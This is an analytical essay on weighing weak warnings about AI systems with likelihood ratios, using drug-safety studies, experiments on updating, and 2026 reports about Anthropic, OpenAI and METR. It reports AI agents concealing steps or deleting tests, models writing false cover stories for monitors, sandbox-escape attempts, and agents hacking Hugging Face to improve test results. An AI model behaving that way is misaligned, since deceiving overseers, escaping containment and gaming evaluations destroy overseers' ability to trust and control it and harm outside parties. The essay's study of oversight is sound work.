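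A warning drawn from a large amount of data may still receive little follow-up. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) examined 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching large databases of reports for drugs with unusually many complaints of one kind. Loke et al. found no study confirming any of the 56, and one study that found no association. They also note that such databases record the number of complaints but not how many people took the drug. An overseer who has user complaints about an AI system but no count of sessions likewise cannot calculate a complaint rate.

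### Two figures that are easy to mistake for hit rates

Anecdotes look much better in another set of drug studies. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) looked for the best evidence available before each medicine was withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. In 330 of the 462 cases (71%), that evidence was case reports. Venning's *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983) traced how doctors had discovered 18 important reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote.

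Both studies started from drugs that turned out badly, or that somebody judged to have done so, so they show how often there was an anecdote when there was a problem. An overseer who has just received an anecdote needs to know how often there is a problem when there is an anecdote, and working that out would require counting the anecdotes that led nowhere too. Similarly, a mechanic who knows only what share of faulty cars make a noise can't work out how likely a noisy car is to have a fault.

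The withdrawals don't prove that the anecdotes were correct, either. Of the 462 products, 179 left the market in only one country, so many regulators elsewhere either did not know of the evidence or were not persuaded by it. Regulators also relied on case reports less often for newer products, citing them for 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s but 35% of the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008. For the whole collection, the median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

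Regulatory action is a poor stand-in for truth in more recent data too. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, studied 603 possible problems that the US Food and Drug Administration had picked out of its database of reports. According to YubaNet, the agency had resolved about 70% of them, and nearly 80% of the resolved ones led to some action, most often a change to the drug's label. But in a closer look at 82 of the 603, published research supported fewer than a third of the actions. The agency may well have had good unpublished reasons for acting. Still, counting a warning as true whenever the regulator acted would give a hit rate more than twice as high as requiring a published study to support it.

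### Why the drug figures transfer poorly to AI

Using Venning's 37% for the coding agent would be a much bigger step than it looks. A hit rate is a posterior, so it depends on a prior, in this case the chance that a medicine new in 1963 had some unknown side effect. To raise a prior of 2% to 37%, the tester's remark would need a likelihood ratio of about 29. A ratio that high would be reasonable for the detailed report about the deleted test, but not for "it seemed to be hiding what it did".

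The reports themselves also differ. Each anecdote in Venning's study named a drug and a medical condition, and both its writer and an editor thought it worth publishing, whereas the tester has made a remark in an interview. But the overseer can check a report more easily than a doctor can, because the overseer can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times by the end of the week. A doctor usually cannot see inside the patient and may be unable to give the drug again without risking another injury. A medicine also stays the same substance for decades, which gave Venning his 18 years, whereas a developer may replace the agent before anyone can finish a study as slow as the ones on contraceptives and heart attacks.

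An AI equivalent of Venning's study would collect every first warning about a set of models, including the dull ones, and record a few months later which had proved correct. Neither METR's catalogue of agent incidents nor the list of ten alarming behaviours with innocent causes was compiled this way, and averaging the two would not produce a base rate.

A company could start such a study on its own, because models are easy to rerun. In the meantime, two lessons from medicine seem safe to apply. Reports with certain features are confirmed much more often than others, and most suspicions stay unresolved unless someone is responsible for resolving them.

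### How people misjudge weak and strong evidence

Even with good numbers, people tend not to update by the right amount. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea how far. Because they are unsure how strong the evidence is, they treat it as somewhat closer to medium strength than it is, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

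Their main experiment used two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it to the participant, who then gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that the card ranged from almost no evidence to very strong evidence, and they could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule. Five hundred people took part, with money at stake.

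The researchers measured the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so doubling the strength squares the ratio. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, so a ratio of 1.02 had the effect of at least 1.04. They treated the strongest cards as about two-thirds as strong as they were, so a ratio of 20 had the effect of about 7. They overreacted to ratios below about 1.8 and underreacted to ratios above it. Although participants overreacted to weak evidence, 96% correctly left their answer at 50% when the card was completely worthless.

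If overseers behaved like these participants, they would slightly underreact to the tester's report. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people treat a ratio of 3 as about 2.6, which would give a posterior of 5.0% instead of 5.8%. The error almost vanishes at a ratio of 1.5 but is serious at a ratio of 10, where the overseer would end up just below 10% when the correct answer is 17%. So a board that worries about overreacting to hunches might do more damage by underreacting to a detailed, well-supported report.

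These conversions are rough, and the point at which people switch from overreacting to underreacting seems to depend on the setting. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. They gave shots in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and shots in the last quarter less than two-thirds. On the curve fitted to their answers, the switch comes at a ratio of only about 1.2, and people would treat a ratio of 3 as about 1.5 and barely react to the tester. Nobody can tell from the card and basketball experiments where the switch would come for a safety board, which has less practice and gets much less feedback.

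The same pattern appeared where people had money at risk. Augenblick and colleagues examined more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and 23 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so they used an indirect test. A belief that moves from 40% to 60% and back has moved a lot without anyone having learned anything. If traders follow Bayes' rule, the movement in their beliefs must, on average, equal the fall in their uncertainty.

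Early in games, and long before the options expired, prices moved too much given how little traders were learning. Near the end, they mostly moved too little. Correct updating would have produced one extra unit of movement for each extra unit of uncertainty removed. The actual figure was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five sports and about 0.7 in the options market. Prices also moved somewhat even when uncertainty was not falling. The markets are less conclusive than the experiments because other habits could produce a similar pattern, but they suggest that the result is not limited to experiments with playing cards.

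Augenblick and colleagues list conditions that their explanation needs, and a vague warning may not meet them. People have to attend to the evidence, but they sometimes ignore very weak news. They also have to know whether the evidence should raise or lower their belief, and a report like "It's behaving differently this week" could be good or bad news. When people are unsure of the direction, the model generally predicts that they will react too little. The paper also cites Kwon and Tang, who found more overreaction to kinds of news that have sometimes had extreme consequences. Warnings about deceptive AI may be news of that kind.

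Later experiments qualify the result further. People can simultaneously neglect more than one feature that affects the strength of evidence. Neglecting one feature can make them too sensitive to another, and they may then overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. Correcting an overseer's judgement by a fixed amount in a fixed direction would therefore be a mistake, and doing the calculation on paper is safer.

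Participants came slightly closer to Bayes' rule in later rounds, and those who scored better on a short test of careful thinking also followed it more closely. When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones for what the information was worth. An overseer might similarly collect a dozen more impressions of the coding agent when the same money would pay for one proper test.

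### Whether invented probabilities are worth having

One objection is that the 2%, 30% and 10% are guesses, so the 5.8% calculated from them is also a guess, though it looks as if it came from data. People also tend to repeat such figures without the assumptions behind them. A week later, a slide may show a 5.8% risk of concealment to people who don't know that the only evidence was a tester's passing remark. Someone who wants the agent released can also get a reassuringly low number by adjusting each guess slightly.

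These are real dangers, and the decimal place should be removed. It is there so people can check the arithmetic, but the inputs support "about 6%" at most. An overseer who refuses to name a probability still acts on one, since closing the file only makes sense if the claim is unlikely. That is the usual defence of naming a number, but it doesn't show that a number made up in a meeting is better than the unspoken judgement it replaces.

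A better reply is to use ranges and see whether the decision would change within them. Suppose the people in the meeting cannot agree on a prior, but all accept that it is between 0.5% and 5% and that the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 10.

| Prior | Posterior if the ratio is 1.5 | Posterior if the ratio is 3 | Posterior if the ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
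| 5% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 34.5% |

The highest figure is almost fifty times the lowest, which supports the objection to the single number. The decision may still be clear. If keeping full logs is easy enough to be worthwhile at a probability of half a percent, the overseer should keep them whichever cell is right. If withdrawing the agent would make sense only above 50%, this one report cannot justify it, and there is no need to settle the prior.

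The hard case is a step that becomes worthwhile at a probability of, say, 10%, however that threshold was set. Three of the nine cells are above it and six are below. The overseer still doesn't know whether to take the step, but now knows what the disagreement is about. At a prior of 2%, the answer depends on whether the likelihood ratio is nearer to 3 or to 10, and so largely on how often testers complain about sound agents, which someone can count.

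People can invent ranges too. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can widen a range until the decision changes, and people who feel sure will make their ranges too narrow. The table is also useful only if the overseer has picked the right claim. If the agent's real fault is that it misreads test results, all nine figures are about the wrong problem. The best protection is probably to keep the inputs next to the result, with the name of whoever supplied each one, and to compare them with the logs when those come in.

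## Judging who is giving the warning and why

The likelihood ratio of 3 for the report on the coding agent applies if its author is an average tester. An overseer usually knows more than that about who is giving a warning. The same words would be different evidence from the engineer who built the agent or from a rival company's salesman, because these people differ in how likely they are to give such a warning when nothing is wrong.

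### Access, skill, track record and incentives

A source who could not have seen the behaviour is equally likely to give the warning whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the tester's words had arrived in an anonymous note, and the overseer thinks the author is equally likely to have watched the agent or to be repeating office gossip. An eyewitness would write the note with probability 30% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, while someone repeating gossip would write it with probability 10% either way. On average, the note has a 20% chance of being written if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2 and the posterior from 5.8% to 3.9%.

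A tester who notices twice as many real problems as the average tester has a ratio of 6, and so does one who raises half as many false alarms. Their warnings deserve equal weight, but the first tester's silence is stronger evidence that there is no problem. It would lower the overseer's estimate from 2% to 0.9%, while the second tester's silence would lower it only to 1.5%.

A track record is the obvious way to estimate these numbers, but individual records are short. If a tester has complained about 2 of 20 builds that turned out sound, her false-alarm rate is probably near 10%, but it could be anything from about 1% to 32%. The ratio could then be anywhere from about 1 to 25. Counting how often a tester's warnings were right can mislead too, because that also depends on how common the fault is. If a tester with an excellent ratio of 10 looks for a fault present in 2% of builds, about one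 in six of her warnings will be right. If a colleague with a ratio of 1.5 looks for a fault present in 80% of builds, six out of seven will be right. The first tester's warnings are much stronger evidence, even though a smaller share of them are right.

Incentives matter when they would lead someone to give the warning whether or not it was true. If there is a 20% chance that the tester wants the project cancelled and would complain whatever she saw, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.6 and the posterior to 3.1%. This adjustment applies only to the part of a warning that nobody can check. A log that shows a deleted test is equally good evidence whether a friend or a competitor found it.

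The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* describes studies in which people believed confident sources more than hesitant ones. Confidence is useful for judging a source mainly when it varies with how much the person knows. The tester was sure about the closing message and unsure about the command that scrolled past, which is a better sign than equal certainty about both.

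The overseer knows little else about her. She watched the session herself and has no known reason to want the agent gone, but nobody has counted her earlier complaints. None of this justifies changing the ratio from 3, so the probability that the agent conceals steps stays at about 6%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Most vague warnings are cheap talk, and so are most reassurances. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a statement can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. In their model, the speaker knows a fact and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both.

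Suppose a tester knows how serious a model's fault is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. The overseer wants a restriction exactly as strict as the fault is serious. The tester is more cautious and wants it 10 points stricter, and the overseer knows this. If the overseer believed her numbers, a tester who had found a fault of 40 would report 50. The overseer would learn to subtract 10, she would add more to compensate, and exact numbers would become meaningless.

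The tester can still convey rough categories. If the tester and overseer differ by 10 points, she can credibly convey at most whether the fault is below or above 30. The overseer responds to "minor" with a restriction of 15 and to "serious" with one of 65, the middle of each range. A tester who has found a fault of exactly 30 wants a restriction of 40, which is equally far from both, so she has nothing to gain by lying about a fault on either side of 30. If the two differed by only 5 points, she could convey three categories, with borders at about 13 and 47. If they differed by 25 or more, she could convey nothing, and the overseer would do best to ignore her.

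So a tester who saw a fault clearly may still give a vague warning, because an overseer who knows she is biased would not believe a more precise one. But the model assumes that the tester knows exactly how serious the fault is, and real testers are often unsure. It also covers only a single exchange, whereas people who work together for years have reputations to protect. Finally, it assumes that exaggerating has no consequences for the tester, which no longer holds if the overseer can check the details afterwards.

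### Warnings that cost their author something

A warning is harder to fake when giving it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would refuse to make. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree because less able workers find it harder to get one. Few people would give up a job or a large sum of money to issue a warning they did not believe. Retaliation also makes speaking up a sacrifice, but it silences people who are right.

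Making a personal sacrifice to give a warning is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose that 60% of researchers in a certain job would come to believe in a danger if it were real, and 40% would if it were not. Suppose also that 5% of believers would resign over the danger, while only 0.1% of non-believers would resign and claim to believe in it. Believers are then 50 times as likely as non-believers to resign in this way, so a resignation is excellent evidence of sincerity. But the likelihood ratio for the danger is just under 1.5, and no sacrifice, however large, could raise it above 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). The overseer would have to know what the researcher saw to raise it further.

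Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a good example. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that his complaint was that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

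Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he is unlikely to have been trying to raise its value, since he accused OpenAI of the same thing. He did gain a huge audience. His post drew about 115 million views or more within a day or two, though some people may have viewed it more than once. He could not have counted on this, since others had issued much the same warning before with far less effect, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

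Outsiders could check parts of what he said. Anthropic has records of when he joined and when his shares would have vested, and developers can search transcripts for his claim that models now think about the fact that they are being tested. Nobody can yet check his claim about where the race will end. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure would lead companies to cut corners later.

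An overseer deciding whether to keep using a particular Claude model therefore learns almost nothing about it from the resignation. The resignation is more relevant to deciding how far to rely on developers to restrain themselves in the future. Even for that decision, people did not really need to establish whether Coxon was sincere. Evan Hubinger, an alignment research lead who stayed at Anthropic, replied that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

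Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, citing AI's sharp acceleration since about the summer as one of his reasons. A company has a commercial motive to deny that its product is dangerous, so its agreement with a critic is some evidence that the critic is right. This evidence is weaker when the company makes AI, because calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

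### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long had to deal with honest sources who may be mistaken and dishonest ones who are occasionally right. Many services have used the Admiralty code since British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters below follow the US Army definitions in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, and the numbers use the code's usual labels.

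| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable, with a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable, with some doubts | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable, with significant doubts | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable |
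| F | Nobody can judge | 6 | Nobody can judge |

Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains that a report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The code's main benefit is that it stops analysts from treating a good reputation as evidence. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* describes a reliable person who has no direct access to the subject and will pass on sincere but wrong information. The grades F and 6 also let an analyst admit ignorance without giving a bad grade. The coding agent's tester would probably get F3, since nobody has counted her complaints and her story is possible but unconfirmed.

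People don't use the code very consistently. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues showed professional intelligence analysts combinations of letters and numbers, some of them more than once, and asked for the probability that the information was accurate. When the two grades agreed, as in B2, the answers were fairly steady. The further apart the grades were, as in A5 or E1, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers.

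The analysts also tended to group the grades, treating the top three levels of each scale as favourable, the next two as unfavourable, and "cannot be judged" as somewhere in between. The two experiments had only about 25 analysts each, so the exact probabilities aren't very reliable. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 analysts and 175 non-experts to rate how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful the information was. It makes sense to rate these separately, because a warning that is probably false can still be useful.

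The inconsistency makes the code awkward to use for AI warnings, because the hard cases are those where the source's reliability and the information's credibility don't match. An excellent engineer may report something that contradicts every evaluation, or a known crank may describe a fault that fits the logs perfectly. The letter and number record the mismatch, but the code has no rule for combining them. Using the number can also count the same beliefs twice, because analysts give better grades to information that fits what they already believe, and the overseer's prior already includes those beliefs. It seems best to use the code for the written record and estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio separately.

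### The unnamed insiders of November 2026

A reader of the November 24, 2026 Axios report would rate nearly all of its two dozen or more insiders F (reliability cannot be judged), because only the journalist, Mills, knows who they are. Mills described them as "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The sources made claims about their colleagues' opinions, the models' behavior and executives' motives. People who follow the internal debates are well placed to report that many colleagues think the strongest models are unsafe to release, though "many" could mean 50 people or 1,000. Sources also described the models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and said that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. To know this first-hand, a source would have to have run the tests or read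 the results, and someone familiar with the debates may have done neither. The claim about motives was that some employees feared executives would put profits before safety.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They could confirm that powerful unreleased models existed, because Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a model can be very good at mathematics and still be easy to control. The report gave no test results, failure rates or model versions for the claim about containment, though an overseer inside either company could look these up in an afternoon.

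Employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to talk to the press, and anonymity lowers the risk. They could still be fired for leaking, which gives their claims some credibility. The companies could also benefit from a story about models too powerful to release. These motives aren't evidence that the claims are false, but each makes the story somewhat more likely to appear even if the models are under control. Two dozen people who work together and read the same messages also may not be independent sources.

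Neither company denied the central claim in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. The replies are evidence for the insiders, because a company with good evidence that its models were under control would probably have offered some of it. The evidence is slight, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

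Six days later, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. These steps do not necessarily confirm the Axios story. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and the company had mentioned a training delay to Axios before the story appeared.

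The pause looks like a costly signal, but it is unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors did not obviously regard the pause as a loss. A month earlier, Amodei had answered a critic by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced the company to take several of these measures. If so, those measures reveal little about its commitment to safety.

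### Intermediaries who have seen the evidence

When the public cannot see the evidence, someone people trust may be able to examine it for them. This arrangement depends heavily on the intermediary. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant code-named Curveball invented a detailed account of biological weapons. German intelligence handled him, and American officials relied on his story with almost no chance to question him. As the story was passed along, more of its detail was kept than of the doubts about it.

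METR had a similar role, with much better safeguards, when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

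An outsider can infer from this that the examples exist and that they lowered the opinion of people who read such material for a living. An overseer whose view of Anthropic's monitoring came from the public report should therefore think somewhat less of that monitoring. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Criticism that appears despite such a right is fairly strong evidence of a problem, although the absence of criticism would have been only weak evidence that all was well. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

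If an intermediary says only that private evidence lowered its confidence in a company's monitoring, an outsider knows which way to move but has to guess how far. Suppose the intermediary instead wrote that its confidence had fallen from 80% to 60%. Its odds would have fallen from 4 to 1.5, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.375. An outsider who started at 50% could apply the same ratio and arrive at about 27%. Publishing both figures would reveal nothing about the private examples.

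An outsider also cannot tell from the review how many examples there were, what they involved, or whether the weakness has since gone. People who had seen the secret details still judged the overall risk to be low, so the secrecy is not a good reason to imagine something terrible. The review doesn't show that Anthropic monitors its models worse than a competitor whose internal evidence nobody has reviewed. It was also fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's own report, so METR could not have noticed a problem that the company had left out or never found.

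Closer access can fix part of this. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese press that, from mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the risk analysis they published. Even preparing for an outside reader can help. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed.

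The new terms still let Anthropic remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and listed what it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters because a conclusion based on ambiguous evidence depends on judgement, and readers cannot check whether they would have judged the evidence the same way.

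The same episode shows what an intermediary can add. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but left out most of the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

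Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a serious objection by the standards of financial auditing, but its effect on the likelihood ratio depends on what METR concludes. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would make a reassuring verdict from METR less informative and its criticism of the company's monitoring more credible. Shared beliefs could have the opposite effect if people who chose to work on AI risk are quicker to see danger in an ambiguous transcript.

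Some overseers can ask to see the evidence behind a warning instead of relying on inference. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. The company refused on December 4, though White (2026), writing on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

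## Adding up many weak reports

Suppose the tester of the coding agent describes her odd session in a public post, and within two weeks the agent's other four testers also report that it seems to hide things. Her report alone raised the probability of concealment from 2% to about 6%. All five reports could raise it to 83% if the other four testers became suspicious on their own, but only to 11% if they didn't.

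### When reports multiply

The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. If each tester has a 30% chance of reporting an agent that conceals steps and a 10% chance of reporting one that doesn't, every independent report triples the odds that the agent conceals steps.

| Independent reports | Combined ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 27 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 81 | 62.3% |
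| 5 | 243 | 83.2% |

Multiplying the ratios works only if one tester's report doesn't make another's more likely, given whether the agent conceals steps. A tester who has read the first post will probably be suspicious of every closing message. Suppose she would file a report 60% of the time if the agent conceals steps and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Reading the post has doubled her chance of reporting a real problem but made a false alarm five times as likely, so the ratio for her report is only 1.2. Four reports like hers multiply the odds by about 2.1. Together with the first report, the ratio is 6.2 and the posterior is 11%. An overseer who counted all five as independent would overstate the combined ratio almost fortyfold.

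Reports can also depend on each other when the testers have never been in contact. Suppose 5% of all builds, whether or not they conceal anything, write closing messages so short that 70% of testers find them furtive. If all five testers then complain, the combined ratio is about 1.3 and the posterior is 2.5%, lower than after a single complaint. This is because short messages would make most testers complain, while only about a third would notice real concealment, so unanimous complaints suggest short messages. The overseer can check this in minutes by reading some closing messages. If they are of normal length, the five reports regain their full weight.

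### Two weak signals of a rare event

People also make the opposite mistake of giving separate pieces of evidence too little weight. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two independent screening tests for it. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait. Of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. A newborn who tests positive on both has a 98.3% probability of having the trait.

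Among 100,000 hypothetical newborns, 1,000 have the trait, and each test finds 700 of them. (The answer is the same whatever share the tests find.) Test A must then give 300 false positives and test B 2,800. Both tests find 490 of the newborns with the trait. Test B wrongly flags fewer than 3% of the newborns without it, so only about 8 of test A's 300 false positives also test positive on B. Of the roughly 498 newborns who test positive on both, 490 have the trait.

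Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia a version of this question, with "a very small proportion" in place of 1%. Only 3% of the 93 students gave an answer high enough to be right. A fifth took the average of the two figures, 45%, and 14% gave the higher one, 70%. Another 14% multiplied them and got 14%, which wrongly treats a second positive test as lowering the probability. The students earned nothing extra for a correct answer and typically spent about two minutes on the question, but the correct answer also surprised many of the economists' colleagues, who knew probability theory well.

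A safety board could easily make the mistake of averaging its members' estimates. If two members share a prior of 2% and each reach 5.8% from separate evidence, their average is 5.8%, but the correct combined figure is 15.5%. Piccione and Rubinstein model a jury that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, a large jury that combines evidence correctly almost always reaches the right verdict, while a large jury that averages acquits almost everyone, guilty or innocent. The model assumes that jurors reason about what the others' votes imply, which Piccione and Rubinstein agree is unrealistic.

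Two hunches are much weaker evidence than the two tests in the newborn example. Only 20% of Test B's positives are right, but a positive raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of about 25. Test A has a ratio of 231. Two testers' impressions with a ratio of 3 each still leave an 84% chance that the agent conceals nothing.

### Signs that reports share an origin

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A report that arrived before the public post cannot have been prompted by it. For later reports, the overseer should ask when the tester first noticed something and whether a message or note from that day confirms it. Memory is poor evidence because someone who has read the post may reinterpret an earlier session that didn't bother her. If one of the four later testers has a note from before the post, the likelihood ratio for her report goes back to 3 and the posterior rises from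 11% to 24%.

Similar wording can also suggest that reports describe the same event. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read 2,297 reports of drug side effects. They found that 901 (39%) were duplicates, which described 237 events, including one with 21 reports. Software that scores the similarity of two texts gave duplicates a median of 0.87 and unrelated reports a median of 0.48.

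The method worked less well on reports about the same drugs and the same kind of harm, which is where an overseer would most need it. When Janiczak and colleagues compared separate reports like these from the same safety review, the median rose to 0.67, and a cutoff that caught 92% of duplicates also flagged 30% of the pairs that described separate events. People who complain that a coding agent hides things will use similar words, so similar wording is a reason to ask the reporters questions before discarding anything. Overseers can't rely on matching basic details instead, because only 16% of the sets of duplicates agreed on all seven details that the FDA staff compared, such as age, sex and the drugs involved.

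The 39% comes from a sample drawn from 12 safety reviews in which the share of duplicates ranged from zero to 94%, so it is not an estimate for drug reports in general. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of the research, cites a duplicate share of 2.5% for the World Health Organization's database and 11% for reports taken from published articles. Many organisations read the same article, and each may file a report on it. A widely read news story about an AI model could produce duplicate warnings in the same way.

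The database's operators use software that compares how probable a match between two reports would be if they described the same event with how probable it would be if they described separate ones. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that this comparison is itself a likelihood ratio, and that a match on a rarely reported drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol. Similarly, two users may independently call an agent "sneaky", but if both misspell a file name the same way, they have probably seen the same screenshot. Even a good system makes many mistakes. In the new version that Barrett and colleagues tested, only 54% of the pairs of drug reports that it flagged were duplicates. Vaccination campaigns make duplicates especially hard to identify because they produce many similar but separate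 reports, and releasing a new agent to thousands of programmers on one morning could do the same.

The remaining check is to ask each reporter what they saw themselves and what they heard from others. Even a respected source may repeat evidence that has already been reported. In the FDA sample, health professionals filed 89% of the duplicates and 68% of the other reports.

The coding agent's four later testers had all read the post, and none has an earlier note or any detail that the post lacked. The overseer should therefore use 11%.

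### Counts without denominators

The calculations for the coding agent apply only if five people tested it. If twenty people tested it and five complained independently, each of the fifteen silent testers would lower the odds that the agent conceals steps, because a tester has a 70% chance of staying silent if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Together, the silent testers would cut the combined ratio from 243 to 5.6 and the posterior from 83% to 10%. An overseer who receives five complaints but doesn't know how many people used the agent can't tell which case applies.

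The same difficulty applies to the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September 2026. According to Mills, these ranged from setting up message boards to hijacking websites, and the total included failed attempts.

If there were 30,000 incidents and all of them came from the companies' test runs, which number in the hundreds of thousands or more, the rate would be one in ten for 300,000 runs and one in a hundred for 3 million. Neither rate would show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because some of the tests are meant to provoke misbehaviour. At the 1.5% rate at which Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, 2 million such runs would produce 30,000 incidents. Calculating a rate for incidents from real use would require the number of real tasks, which the article doesn't give.

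Mills took the large number of incidents as a sign that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The number does suggest that the public had heard of only a small fraction of the incidents. But it is much weaker evidence that models had become less trustworthy, because a company would also find more incidents if it doubled its testing or improved its monitoring.

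Some incidents matter even when their rate is unknown. Mills describes one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. One such event shows that this can happen, and people could reasonably demand better safeguards without knowing how many test runs went well.

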